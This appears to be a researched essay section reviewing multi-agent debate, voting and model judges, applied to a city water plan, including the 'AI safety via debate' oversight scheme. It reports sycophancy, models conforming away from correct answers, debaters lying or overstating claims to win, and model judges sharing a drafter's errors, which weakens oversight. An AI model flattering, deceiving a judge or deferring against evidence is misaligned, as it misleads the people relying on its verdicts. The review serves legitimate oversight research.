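Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared voting before and after debate. They gave five copies of a model questions from seven standard tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They took a vote on the opening answers, let the copies debate for up to five rounds, then took another vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, one copy working alone averaged 72.1%, the vote before debate reached 76.9%, and the best of nine debate arrangements reached 73.8%. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

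Debate lowered accuracy most on arithmetic. The Qwen copies' opening vote was right 99% of the time, but after three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, their vote was right 67% of the time. On medicine and commonsense questions, debate beat the opening vote by a point or two, but the opening vote used only the five initial answers, while debate required further rounds.

To explain the pattern, Choi and colleagues describe each copy as if it kept a tally of support for every possible answer. If $\alpha_{t-1}^{(k)}$ is the support for answer $k$ after round $t-1$, the copy gives answer $k$ with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. When the copy reads the answers of a round, its own included, it adds one to the tally for each answer it sees:

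$$\alpha_{t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{t-1}^{(k)} + c_{t}^{(k)},$$

where $c_t^{(k)}$ is the number of answers in favour of $k$. Let $S$ be the total of the tally, $n$ the number of answers read, and $p_{t-1}$ the right answer's share. If the copies are on average as likely to be right as the reader is, the reader can expect $n\,p_{t-1}$ of the answers to be right, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n} = p_{t-1}.$$

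Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale because its expected next value always equals its current value. If a copy's tally holds ten points, six of them for the right answer, it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and can expect three to be right, which brings the tally to nine points out of fifteen, or 60% again. If all five are right, its chance of answering correctly rises to 73%. If only one is right, its chance falls to 47%. Individual debates drift far in both directions, but accuracy does not improve on average. In the experiments, too, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round.

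Debate can make a panel's majority vote less accurate even when the average accuracy of its members stays the same. If five independent copies of a model each have a 60% chance of answering a two-way question correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all give the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because the panel has lost the benefit of separate attempts. This probably explains part of debate's poor results, and it is a good reason for a drafter to save the critics' first answers before letting them read one another's.

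The calculation also suggests that debating with weak models lowers a strong model's support for the right answer. Suppose a copy has eight of its ten points on the right answer and reads five answers, each with a 50% chance of being right. The expected share of its points on the right answer falls from 80% to 70%, because its tally moves towards the average of what it reads.

The theorem assumes that models respond only to a tally of answers, in which a proof counts no more than a guess. A model that checked the reasons would instead give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones, and its accuracy would rise over the rounds. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could help by using the answer key to stop any copy that got a question right from changing its answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate.

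Nobody has an answer key in practice, so Choi and colleagues tried steering the copies towards the previous round's majority instead. This raised the average to at most 76.3%, which was better than ordinary debate but below the opening vote's 76.9%. Training might do more, though *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that most methods improve a model that works alone and do not prepare it for debate.

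### How debate turns right answers wrong

Wynn and colleagues tested debate in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed here from strongest to weakest. They compared the vote on the opening answers with the vote after two rounds of debate, for ten combinations of models on three tests. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistrals answering academic questions. Groups made up mostly of strong models lost less accuracy, but two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral still fell from 74.6% to 72.4% on commonsense questions.

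When the models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group had given it. This is what happens in the second ending of the water example. It is a problem for drafters, because a critic that finds a flaw the others missed will at first be the only one raising it.

A model can do better by rechecking its answers alone than by debating. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which a model rechecks its own answer without seeing other answers. In the most extreme case, Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, solved 24.7% of a set of hard maths problems on its first try, 48.3% after rechecking alone, and 20.7% after debate. Debate also used more than twice as much compute as rechecking.

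Debate had its best result on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one, a spy, may do either. The models had to work out who was who from what the characters said about one another. Each model first proposed a full solution. The models then debated one character at a time, and each could revise its view of that character afterwards. The groups solved 17% of the puzzles with four characters before the debate and 69% after it. With eight characters, they solved 3% before and 36% after.

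These gains are far larger than those in any of the other tests, probably in large part because of the kind of question. A model can check a proposed role against what the characters have said, so it can confirm a good objection. The procedure also made every model work through each character separately, which the models had not done in their opening answers. Wu and colleagues compared the end of each debate with its beginning, so some of the gain may come from this extra reasoning, which each model could have done alone.

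Even here the majority had a strong influence. Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases in one of its groups. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Other things being equal, groups with no clear majority in their opening answers also did better.

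Critics cannot check a forecast of water demand 25 years ahead the way they can check the answer to a puzzle, so they are more likely to go along with the majority.

### Persuasion, conformity and asking again

A model may change its answer after reading the others because their argument convinced it or because they outnumbered it. Psychologists call the second conformity when people do it. Sycophancy is a related tendency to favour a user's apparent beliefs over the correct answer. Developers may unintentionally encourage sycophancy when they train models on human ratings, since people tend to like replies that agree with them.

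Wynn and colleagues asked whether sycophancy towards users also makes models defer to one another. Cash bonuses for correct answers reduce partisan bias in surveys of people, so the researchers told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The number of changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases it rose. The models received no actual payoff, so this shows only that mentioning rewards in the prompt is a weak remedy.

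A model can also change its answer just because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the influence of other models in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had copies of GPT-4o answer difficult academic questions and then reconsider under different conditions. In one, each copy received no new information. In another, it saw the other copies' answers, and in a third, it saw their reasoning too.

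Copies that saw only the others' choices changed 46.9% of their answers. Not all of these changes can be attributed to conformity, because in 55% of those cases the copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. When a copy had kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to another copy's answer 29.3% of the time once it could see the others' choices. Hao and colleagues treat this rate as the strict measure of conformity.

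Seeing the choices alone raised the rate of change by 7 to 10 percentage points, and seeing the reasoning added only about 4 more. For GPT-4o, the number of copies on each side seems to have mattered more than their reasoning. The order of the two effects was different for some other models, including Qwen3-Plus, so this pattern does not hold for all language models.

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) tested whether models change their answers when they see no arguments, only how many of their peers disagree. Each model answered yes-or-no questions on topics such as green energy, after being reminded of its previous answer and told what percentage of its peers had said the opposite. Models rarely switched when few peers disagreed, but switching rose sharply past a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers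 to disagree before it switched, whereas GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did. The threshold for switching from yes to no also differed from the threshold for switching from no to yes.

The two thresholds are for models from 2024, and later models will have different ones. The difference between the thresholds matters more to a drafter than their exact values. If one critic on a panel changes its position when a minority disagrees and another keeps its position when two-thirds disagree, the panel's final agreement partly reflects which model changes position first. A drafter could reduce this effect by passing objections between critics without saying how many raised each one, so that each model responds only to the reasons.

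### Questions with no right answer

Most decisions in a long-term plan are closer to opinion questions than to exam questions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied debates on 50 questions from international opinion surveys. One was whether people agree that "a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl". These questions have no answer key, so Qian measured what the models said to one another and what they then chose.

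The panels had two or three members and were of three kinds. Same-model panels consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and same-family panels consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. Mixed-family panels combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Each member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns. With every reply, a member reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now preferred, but the other members saw only the reply.

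Qian varied the tone from turn to turn. A friendly instruction told the member to seek common ground, a hostile one told it to test the other's position and not to agree without a substantive reason, and in neutral turns there was no instruction about tone. Across all the panels, members reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones. The panels of two show how much the choice of models mattered (in percentages of replies):

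| Panel of two | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| Mixed family | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

Under hostile instructions, copies of one model qualified their agreement, while models from different developers shifted to disagreement much more often. Panel members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. These self-reported labels broadly matched the text of the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not on any panel, read a sample of the replies without seeing the labels and gave the same rating in 82 to 92% of cases.

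Panel members rarely changed their choices. In panels of two, they switched options in 4.1 to 5.2% of turns. Qian found that a member's first and last choices in a debate matched in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the panel. Mixed-family panels voiced far more disagreement than the others but switched about as rarely.

Part of this stability may arise because many members started with the same option as their partner, which left them nothing to switch to. This seems likely, since members with no instruction about tone strongly agreed with 65 to 92% of the messages they received. Partners who chose the same option could still dispute each other's reasons, as happened with the question about university. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement. Terra, under a hostile instruction, attacked Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right.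 Inkling conceded both points, rewrote its explanation and kept its answer.

To test the effect of real opposition, Qian privately instructed one member of each two-member, mixed-family panel to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies and changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 25.7% and 6.4% in the original debates.

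These results give drafters reason to distinguish a critic's arguments from its own policy choice. A critic told to be hostile could write three pages against releasing the city's reservoir site and still choose to release it if the drafter asked for a decision. The three pages might contain a useful argument, but they would not be evidence that the critic favours another policy. A drafter who wants to know which policy it favours should ask for its choice separately. Similarly, a friendly exchange may end in warm agreement without having changed anyone's recommendation.

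Voting doesn't help much with questions like these either. If nine models vote on whether to keep the site, the result shows only what those nine models tend to recommend. A majority is informative on a maths problem because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match. On a disputed value judgement, models may agree for reasons unrelated to being right. Nobody can take a majority vote on a whole document, so when Choi and colleagues had copies of a model debate their summaries of news articles, they had to compare the best summary in each round with a reference text. The scores barely changed.

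### Stubborn or principled?

It is easy to judge whether a model was right to hold its position when the question has a known answer. For example, a model should keep the correct solution to a logic puzzle when two other models argue for a wrong one, but should give up a wrong solution after seeing a proof that it is wrong. Qian's questions are matters of opinion, where, as Qian notes, staying consistent is not necessarily correct and changing is not necessarily a mistake.

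Some of the results suggest that the members had decent reasons for sticking with their options. When a partner pushed back and the member strongly agreed with the objection, the member switched options in every sampled case in the same-model and same-family panels, and in 55% of cases in the mixed-family ones. There were only 55 such turns in total. In one that Qian describes, the partner had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the member had overlooked. Qian concludes that such discoveries are rare when every member works from the same prompt and the same general knowledge, which would mean the models mostly had nothing new to tell one another. The forced opponents were also arguing on command, and if their arguments were poor, a sensible reader would not have been persuaded.

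Other results look more like stubbornness. For the two open-weight models, Qian could read the probability each model assigned to each option. When Qwen3.8-27B saw only the question, it gave a probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to hold. Once its own answer was part of the conversation, that probability rose to 93.0% and then hardly moved, whatever the partner wrote. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. A model may be treating its earlier answer as settled simply because the answer is in the conversation.

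The jump may have a more favorable explanation, though. Qian took these readings with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas the answers in the debate came after reasoning, so the model may have been unsure at first and become confident after thinking the question through. Arguments also had some effect that the final choices didn't show. After a partner's pushback, the rating Qwen3.8-27B was most likely to give its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Neutral filler text of the same length did not have that effect.

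The filler shows that the model responded to an argument's content, but not whether it responded to the argument's quality. Testing that would take pairs of good and bad arguments for the same conclusion, and a principled reader should change its position more in response to the good one. Another test would be to plant an answer in the conversation that the model never gave. If the model defended the planted answer as firmly as its own, its firmness would come from the transcript and would be little evidence about its reasons.

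A drafter can try a version of this on the water plan. The model that objected to the demand forecast recommended keeping the reservoir site. In a fresh conversation, the drafter can tell the same model that it recommended releasing the site and ask whether it stands by that. If it does, the drafter should give very little weight to its firmness in the original exchange and consider only its argument about hotter summers and new industry.

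## Who decides when the critics disagree

A drafter who has discounted how firmly each critic holds its position still has to deal with the objection. In the water plan, what happens to the reservoir site depends on whether demand falls by 0.5% a year, as the drafter expects, or by 0.3%, as a critic expects. A judge has to rule only on that dispute, which is much less work than writing the plan.

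The drafter can put the dispute to a vote of several models, give it to one model that took no part in the argument, refer it to an official, or leave it unresolved and print both figures. A vote is easy to hold but often adds little. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model judges with people who had voted on the same pairs of answers, and found that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites a study of twelve judges in which the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve chose the same answer. A vote adds especially little when the voters are copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how closely the errors of such copies match, on a scale where 1 means that they always err together, and got 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models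 on one test.

### Why judging might be easier than answering

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the best-known argument for relying on a judge. It proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

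In their example, two models debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, instead of comparing every destination in the world. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both models.

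Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let $H$ be a judge that can carry out only quick checks. Alone, it can answer a question $q$ only if a quick check settles it. If one adviser may supply a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can also confirm any answer that has a checkable proof, written $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. With an opponent, the judge can confirm claims of the form

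$$\exists x\,\forall y.\;H(q,x,y),$$

meaning that some statement $x$ survives every possible reply $y$. Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns and perfect play, the quick judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

The same method can settle a dispute over a long calculation. Suppose demand starts at 180 million litres and falls by 0.5% a year, and two models disagree about its level after 30 years. One calculates 155 million and the other 150 million. Each then gives its figure for year 15, where the right answer is 167 million. If they agree there, the mistake is in the second half of the period, and otherwise it is in the first. Halving the period in this way at most five times narrows the dispute to a single year, and the judge only has to multiply one number by 0.995.

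This works because the rule for each year is fixed. Irving and colleagues point out that it fails when every step involves chance. Suppose demand falls by 0.5% in an average year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A dishonest debater could claim that it will rise by 0.5% in every one of the 30 years. A rise that large happens in about one year in six, so no single year looks odd to the judge. But demand would end at 209 million litres, and the chance of it getting that high is roughly one in 50 million if the years are independent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced debates that can handle chance and require far less computation from the honest side. These may stop a debater from assuming improbable luck, but they don't show whether the average fall will be 0.5% or 0.3%.

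The argument also depends on several other conditions. The debaters must be about equally strong, or the better one can tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They must also debate nearly as well as possible, which Irving and colleagues hoped to achieve by training models against each other, whereas a drafter today usually just prompts them. The judge must be able to settle the last point in dispute and be willing to give up a false belief. Finally, somebody must have access to the facts. In the paper's example, debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same is true of water demand in 30 years' time, which nobody can observe yet.

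Forecasts are also hard to debate because they usually combine many weak pieces of evidence (weather, appliances, new industry), while a debate follows one line of argument to its end. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A simple program had to identify a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the program was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer. A policy drafter can easily require a similar commitment by having both sides write down their forecasts before they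 argue.

### How judges have done in tests

Early tests with language models compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer it has been assigned, right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2024, Khan and others gave judges questions about a passage that only the debaters could read and quote. Debate did better than consultancy, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. The same year, Kenton and others found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic. Some of the early benefit therefore came from giving evidence to a judge who lacked it. This is still useful to a council member who will never read the technical appendix of a water plan.

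Elasky and colleagues then tested judges that had access to all the information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed the solution for a weaker judge. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right solutions from wrong ones with a critic than under consultancy, mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal did not measurably help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a drafter can easily test whether a critic outperforms the judge by giving both some documents with known faults.

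People gained more than models did in a large experiment on little-known scientific and technological topics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since guessing would give 50%, the debate mostly corrected wrong beliefs and left people only a little better than chance. The accuracy of majority votes rose further, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting the judges talk to one another afterwards did not improve accuracy.

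Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief about the topic before the debate, to see whether argument would correct it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges drawn from several models, which did not have to agree, gained six points from discussion. Requiring consensus therefore seems to be a mistake, at least for copies of one model.

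Human judges have weaknesses too. In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts on detective puzzles 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Debaters who argue to win

How debaters behave also affects what a judge can learn from them. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two models debate whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In competitive debates, each model defended an assigned side before a judge. In consensus debates, the models tried to agree. In collaborative debates, they tried to supply what the other had missed, reviewed their own claims, stated their confidence, and quoted evidence that a program checked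 word for word against the source.

The scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalise missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini was both a debater and the judge.

| Method | Partner: Llama 3.1 70B | Partner: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Partner alone | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 24.9 |
| Consensus debate | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 82.1 |

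In competitive debates, models misstated what the task required and made overconfident claims, which led the judge to miss many mistakes. Consensus debate worked when the partners were about equally good, but a strong model paired with a weaker one tended to give up correct judgements to reach agreement. Collaborative debate did best in both pairings, though its gain over the better model working alone was modest. With comparable partners, the gain was 2.1 to 2.6 points across ten repeated runs.

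Chen and colleagues explain the failure of competitive debate with a formula for how far a message $m$ should move a judge:

$$l = \log\frac{p(m \mid \text{the fault is real})}{p(m \mid \text{the fault is not real})}.$$

A critic told to attack the water plan will call the demand forecast reckless whether or not it is. The objection is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should learn nothing from it. Now suppose a critic quotes two passages that count the same 10 million litres. If critics can do this for 90% of plans that really count the water twice, and for 10% of plans that only seem to, the likelihood ratio is 9. A judge who began with even odds should now be 90% sure that the plan counts the water twice.

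This result does less damage to the 2018 proposal than it appears to, because Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own side, even the same one. It is stronger evidence against prompts that tell a critic to destroy a draft whatever its merits. Such a critic may still find real faults, but a judge should give weight only to those the critic can demonstrate. Swapping one judge for another changed the average score by only 0.03 points in collaborative debate, compared with 22.88 in competitive debate.

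Even the order of the arguments can decide the outcome. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten copies of a model answer logic, geometry and maths questions, read one another's answers and answer again. They repeated this with nine models. In some runs they used the answer key to place the correct answers last in the text that every copy read. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on logic from 41.2% to 64.0%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 87.2% to 90.4%. In another test they started with 40 answers on one side and added opposing answers after them. About 20 opposing answers were enough to swing the result by half, whether or not they were correct.

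Policy disputes have no answer key. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need one, placing last the answer that most copies shared, but the gains were smaller, at most 9.6 points. On a question of opinion, this method would simply favor the majority view. A drafter is better off asking the judge to rule twice, swapping the order of the objection and the reply, and treating a changed verdict as no verdict. This is worth doing even with strong judges. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers changed places.

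### When the judge shares the draft's mistake

An obvious precaution is to choose a judge that didn't write the draft. In the TriAdReview experiments, DeepSeek ruled on some of its own refusals. But choosing a different model may not be enough, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) showed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in free text, and nine model judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. All the models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each one was and how closely its answers matched each judge's.

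Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%. Every judge also tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it more, including those outside its own family, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

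These judges need not have recognised related models or meant to favour them. A judge with no answer key compares an answer with its own beliefs, so a false answer looks right if the judge shares the writer's false belief. Suppose that 20 drafts in a hundred contain a particular wrong assumption. A judge that makes the same mistake only one time in five, independently of the drafter, will pass about four of them. If its training has given it the same habit as the drafter, it might make the mistake in 15 of those 20 cases and pass all 15. It will also overrule a critic who objects to these drafts, and the record will show that an outside judge considered the objection and found it unfounded.

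Goel and colleagues used open models from 2024, and the bias was weaker for the larger judges. But their questions had right answers, so they could detect it. With a national strategy, a shared assumption would produce the same high marks, and nobody could tell that they were too high. A drafter can reduce this danger by asking the judge to check the evidence in front of it, such as a quotation or a sum, before asking whether the forecast is plausible.

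### What judges reward in policy debates

Only a few systems use a model to judge arguments about policy. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which takes part in American competitive policy debate, a school and college contest in which one side proposes a plan and the other attacks it. Teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents search more than three million pieces of quoted evidence from past tournaments, then write the speeches and rebuttals. In 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people, the system won 85% with Gemini as judge and 80% with Claude. Roush and colleagues also report 83% with GPT-4.1, which isn't a possible share of 20 rounds. Five experienced coaches preferred the system's arguments to human ones, rating their quality 4.32 against 3.65 out of 5, but they compared only three of each.

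Roush and colleagues publish one complete round, on a proposal for a North American union modelled on the European Union, along with the judge's five reasons for voting against it. The reasons were, in order, that the plan went further than the wording of the set topic allowed, that the affirmative side had broken a convention about how teams may present alternatives, that shared institutions would provoke a political backlash, that closer cooperation between the three governments would work equally well, and that the plan would marginalise Indigenous nations. The first two concern the rules of the contest, which a government choosing a policy has no reason to care about.

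The judge also described the negative side's arguments as "unrebutted", although the affirmative side had answered each one. In other decisions, it often praised dense evidence and line-by-line replies. This suits a contest where a team loses any point it fails to answer, but it could distort the review of a real plan. A critic that files 40 objections would gain from every one the drafter had no time to answer, and the only serious one might be far down the list. Irving and colleagues instead wanted a judge who treats one proven flaw as sufficient.

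The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different contest in July 2026, in Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*. He believes that conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with details specialists know, and that when specialists say so, people accuse them of political bias. Language models repeat the conventional view when asked directly, but they have learned most of the details and will acknowledge a conflict once somebody points it out.

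In the proposed procedure, two debaters and a model judge each publish a short opening position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis and a new position. After three cycles, the model's last position is the verdict. The participants might agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, so they don't have to argue about it again.

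One reader objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so the contest would become a search for magic phrases. The results on competitive debate support this worry, and the proposal doesn't include a program to check quotations, although adding one would be simple. Another reader disputed that people see models as impartial, arguing that all sides already accuse them of bias and that nobody can refute the accusation because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict. The published scores would only partly answer this objection. Anyone could see which submission moved the model from, say, 70 to 45, and could rerun the debate with another model or with the submissions in a different order, but the scores wouldn't explain why the model started at 70.

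The agreed framework matters more than it seems to in the proposal. A judge applying economic efficiency to the reservoir site would compare what buyers would pay for 2,000 homes with what water users would pay to avoid a shortage, so people with little money would count for less on both sides. The participants can accept that, but by agreeing to the framework they will have settled much of the dispute before the first analysis arrives.

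### What a judge can check in a thirty-year plan

A judge can check a citation by confirming that the quoted words appear in the source, which a simple program can do, and then reading the source to see whether it supports the claim. It can redo the arithmetic and look for contradictions, such as a housing chapter that assumes 2,000 new homes and a water chapter that leaves out their residents. It can also list the assumptions the plan depends on and ask for any the drafter left unstated.

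For the water plan, the judge can calculate how much depends on the disputed forecast. Supply in the final year will be 160 million litres a day, and demand starts at 180 million. The yearly fall $r$ at which the two just meet satisfies

$$180\,(1-r)^{30} = 160,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.39\%$. If demand falls faster than that, the city has enough water without the reservoir, and if it falls more slowly, it doesn't. The drafter's 0.5% and the critic's 0.3% lie on either side. The judge can require the plan to print this number, and no later event will make that ruling wrong.

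A model asked to decide can't determine whether the future figure will be above or below 0.39%. It will still give a verdict, probably with good reasons, and a hurried reader could mistake that verdict for a finding. Even with an agreed forecast, the council would have to weigh the 2,000 homes against the risk of a shortage.

Leaving a dispute open also creates a problem, since a drafter could escape any awkward objection by calling it a matter of opinion. Irving and colleagues foresaw this and proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance only if the debater shows that the ignorance is justified, and that the opponent win by proving that the question can be answered. For example, if the drafter says that nobody can know how fast demand will fall, the critic may produce the city's own meter readings. If the fall in those readings has already slowed to 0.2% a year, the judge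 should rule that the plan needs a new forecast.

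## Why critics that make the same errors add less than their number suggests

A judge can rule only on objections that a critic has raised, so a drafter who worries that two critics have missed something may ask five or fifteen. The more often the critics make the same errors, the less the extra ones add.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic case for a large panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who analysed majority votes in 1785. Each voter chooses between two options, one right and one wrong. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the voters must also be equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another. With an odd number of voters, the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right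 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 95% with fifteen.

Independence means that one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether the others are mistaken too. Fifteen copies of a model that always answered alike would not be independent at all, and their majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Panels of different models fall somewhere between full independence and identical answers.

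### How many independent critics a panel is worth

Suppose $n$ critics each estimate the cost of the reservoir in the water plan, and the drafter takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two critics have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the total error consists of $n$ separate variances and $n(n-1)$ shared terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

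$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of critics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five critics with $\rho = 0.5$ count as $5/3$, or about 1.67, independent critics. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is 2 here, so such critics can never be worth more than two independent ones. If a single estimate of the reservoir's cost is typically off by £100 million, the average of five independent estimates is off by about £45 million. With $\rho = 0.5$ the average is off by about £77 million, and adding more critics can't bring that below £71 million. Even a weak correlation has this effect in a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation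 of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of independent voters among nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number was 2.18, and adding more models like them could not raise it above about 2.6. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

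When all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters of the same ability who all agreed. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people from the human labels, and these were equivalent to 5.8 independent voters on the same task. That comparison somewhat favours people, because their own majority defined the right answers.

Shared errors also remove the certainty that Condorcet's theorem promises. In the model of Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each voter's verdict depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all voters. In a very large group the private parts cancel out and the common part remains. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and the hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, the majority's error rate approaches

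$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. With that value, voters who are each wrong 20% of the time still produce a wrong majority about 14% of the time, however many of them vote. (Correlations between hidden scores run higher than correlations between errors, so this 0.6 doesn't belong in the formula for the effective number.)

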